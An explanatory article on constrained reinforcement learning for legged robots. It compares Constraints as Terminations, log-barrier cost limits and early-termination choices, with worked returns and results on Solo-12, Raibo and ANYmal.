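The table shows the return for a robot that repeats the same violation on every step, with γ = 0.99 and a worst violation of 2 newton-metres.

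| Torque above the limit | $p^{\max}$ | δ | Return at +1 per step | Return at −0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.5 N m | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 44 | −22 |
| 0.5 N m | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 13 | −6.5 |
| 2 N m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.9 | −1.5 |

When the reward is positive, even a small violation substantially reduces the total reward if it is repeated, and a larger one reduces it more. The robot therefore benefits from reducing a violation before it can eliminate it. A rule that ended the episode at any violation would treat violations of 0.5 and 2 newton-metres the same.

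The objective differs from the original reward in several ways. It doesn't penalize a torque just below the limit, so the robot has no reason to save energy there. The penalty for a violation depends on how much reward the robot would otherwise receive, so a robot that walks well loses more than one that is struggling. The penalty also depends on the other robots' violations. As the worst violation shrinks from 2 newton-metres to 0.5, the termination probability for the same excess of 0.5 rises from a quarter of its maximum to the maximum. Since δ uses only the largest value among the constraints, a second, smaller violation on the same step adds no penalty.

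### Why the reward can't be negative

In the last column of the table, the robot that stays within the limit has the lowest return, and the one with the largest violation has the highest. Raising the termination probability δ changes the critic's target in proportion to $-(r + \gamma\hat v(s'))$, so when the expected return from this step on is negative, a higher δ raises the target.

Exceeding torque limits is a worse problem than the incentive to fall. A robot can exceed a torque limit almost immediately and again on every step while it stays upright, so episodes might look normal in length while the robot learns to strain its motors.

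Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is never negative. They say any reward with a lower bound can meet this assumption, because the designer can add a constant. But the constant works like an alive bonus and increases the reward the robot loses by violating a constraint. The usual squared penalties have no lower bound, so no constant is certain to keep the reward from going negative.

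CaT (Constraints as Terminations) turns the torque, acceleration and smoothness penalties into constraints. The remaining reward, for velocity tracking, is never negative, so the robot has no incentive to end an episode early. A designer who adds CaT to an existing reward and keeps the squared penalties would need to clip the total at zero or check that the expected return stays positive throughout training.

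### Results on the Solo-12 robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 individual constraints. They set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the base or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, including those on joint torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which is itself a penalty curriculum.

The first comparison used robots trained in simulation on flat ground, with four random seeds per method. N-P3O is the paper's version of an earlier algorithm that handles constraints through separate terms in the training objective.

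| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| $p^{\max}$ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strict versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so ending the episode at any violation leaves it with no reward to learn from. The comparison with N-P3O is less reliable, because they wrote that version themselves and had to turn two of the gait constraints into rewards before it converged.

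They then tested the trained policies on a real obstacle course, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of the four seeds. One version of CaT received a reward for tracking the commanded velocity, and another treated tracking as a constraint. Both enforced rules about walking style only on flat ground. A third version used the tracking reward but enforced the style rules everywhere.

| Version | Stairs, sideways | 24 cm platform | Average over four obstacles | Time above the torque limit |
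|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules everywhere | 40% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Tracking as a reward | 42.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Tracking as a constraint | 85% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The robots with a tracking reward often would not climb the stairs sideways. The chance of losing future reward through a violation, δ, can make a robot halt, just as a risk of falling can. With Rudin and colleagues' weights for the tracking reward and a command to move at 1 metre per second without turning, a perfect crossing would be worth less than standing still once δ exceeded about 0.019 on every step. With $p^{\max}$ = 0.25, a violation 7 per cent as large as the worst in the batch would be enough.

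When tracking is a constraint, a robot that stands still violates it, so it can no longer avoid the risk by not moving. Chane-Sane and colleagues similarly suggest that the version with a tracking constraint explores unsafe behaviour more readily in order to meet it. That version succeeded more often but spent over three times as long above the torque limit.

### Limits on expected cost

In CaT, the sign of the reward matters because a violation acts through the reward. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, keep the two apart. They look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected costs stay within set limits:

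$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

$J_{C_k}$ is the expected discounted sum of cost *k*. Some costs equal 1 on steps when something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, so limiting them restricts how often it happens. Others are physical quantities, such as the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. If the designer wants an average cost of at most $D_k$ per step, the discounted limit is $d_k = D_k/(1-\gamma)$.

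To enforce the limits, Kim and colleagues add a *logarithmic barrier* to the return:

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. The paper sets *t* to 100. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.025 per step, the limit on the discounted cost, $d_k$, is 2.5. If a robot's average cost is 0.002 per step, a small increase in the discounted cost lowers the objective by about 0.004 times that increase. At 0.024 per step, it lowers the objective by 0.1 times the increase. The objective therefore provides little incentive to reduce a cost that is already low but a strong incentive to stay within the limit.

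The logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its limit, and an untrained robot exceeds many of the limits. Kim and colleagues therefore replace each violated limit with a temporary one, equal to the current cost plus 2 per cent of $d_k$. In the example, a robot that bumps its body on 40 per cent of steps has a discounted cost of 40, so its temporary limit is 40.05. As the cost falls, the limit falls with it until it reaches $d_k$, which is 2.5. As with a penalty curriculum, the requirements get stricter as the robot improves, but each limit moves separately and the reward weights stay the same.

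Kim and colleagues keep only three reward terms, for velocity tracking, torque and smooth actions. They use eleven constraints for the rest, including joint limits, body contact, posture, gait and foot height. By comparison, they count between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier systems. In simulation they trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The only reward weight they retuned was the one on torque, though they also adjusted some limits to suit each robot's size and shape.

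All seven robots stayed within their limits. The hardware tests covered two four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on stairs, slopes and loose ground. Raibo climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. Over 25 minutes of outdoor walking, its joints exceeded their permitted ranges of angle, speed and torque at rates of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, well below the limit of 0.025.

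They also compared their method with a twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo. When they moved both set-ups to the heavier ANYmal C, the robot trained with constraints still tracked well, while the one trained on rewards alone got much worse. On Raibo, the robot trained on the twelve-term reward tracked more accurately, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498. When they gave their method the same type of exponential tracking reward, its error fell to 0.367. In a smaller example, correcting body contact, foot slip and gait took nine rounds of adjustment with reward weights and three with constraints. The same people designed and tuned both versions, so the counts are only a rough guide to the effort saved.

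Constraints alone do not make the reward positive. Kim and colleagues' three reward terms are all zero or below, so a robot would gain by falling if a fall stopped both rewards and costs, and the constraint limits might not prevent this. A limit of 0.025 permits one violating step in 40, so a robot whose trunk touched the ground only on the last step of every 50-step episode would stay within it. A fall that spent more steps outside the permitted range of height and tilt would violate the separate constraint on those.

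The trained robots made forbidden body contact on only 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of steps, so they evidently hadn't learned to fall repeatedly. But a designer who combines this method with ordinary early termination should compare the return from falling with the return from staying up. The exponential tracking reward is positive, which helps make staying up the better option.

### Leaving the robot on the ground

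If a fall doesn't end the episode, the robot can't escape its losses by falling, and its return depends on the rewards it receives on the ground. The following comparison is calculated, not measured in training, using Rudin and colleagues' weights, a plain forward command and γ = 0.99. It assumes that a robot lying still receives no penalties.

| Behaviour | Return if a fall ends the episode | Return if the episode continues |
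|---|---|---|
| Smooth gait | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Standing still | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Lowering the trunk, then lying still | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Rough walk | −1.6 | −1.6 |

Removing termination makes lowering the trunk more attractive, because the robot still earns 0.52 per second on the ground, mostly for not turning. A robot already lying down has a return of +1.0, higher than the return for standing, because lying needs no torque. It would gain if it learned to walk smoothly, but not if it got up and walked badly or just stood.

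Without termination, the fallen state has a value of $r_{\text{lie}}/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero, where $r_{\text{lie}}$ is the reward per step for lying still. Leaving the episode running therefore acts like a termination penalty if $r_{\text{lie}}$ is negative and like a bonus for falling if it is positive. With these weights, a penalty of more than 0.1 per second for trunk contact would make standing better than lying. Rudin and colleagues' collision weight of 0.001 is far too small to do this.

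The other drawback is wasted simulation. If a robot falls after 25 steps and can't get up, it spends the remaining 975 steps of a 1,000-step episode on the floor. Of the 98,304 steps that 4,096 robots collect for an update, on average only about 2,500 would come from robots that hadn't yet fallen. With termination and an immediate reset, nearly all of the steps would come from such robots.

A robot can learn to get up if the reward favours it. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate recovery policy that started from random fallen positions and was penalised for not being upright. The real ANYmal righted itself from all nine positions they tried. Training took 79 days of simulated time and eleven hours of computing, compared with nine days and four hours for walking. These figures suggest that a designer who wants the robot to get up should expect considerably more training, but they don't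 measure how much extra training walking would need without termination, because recovery is a different task with its own reward.
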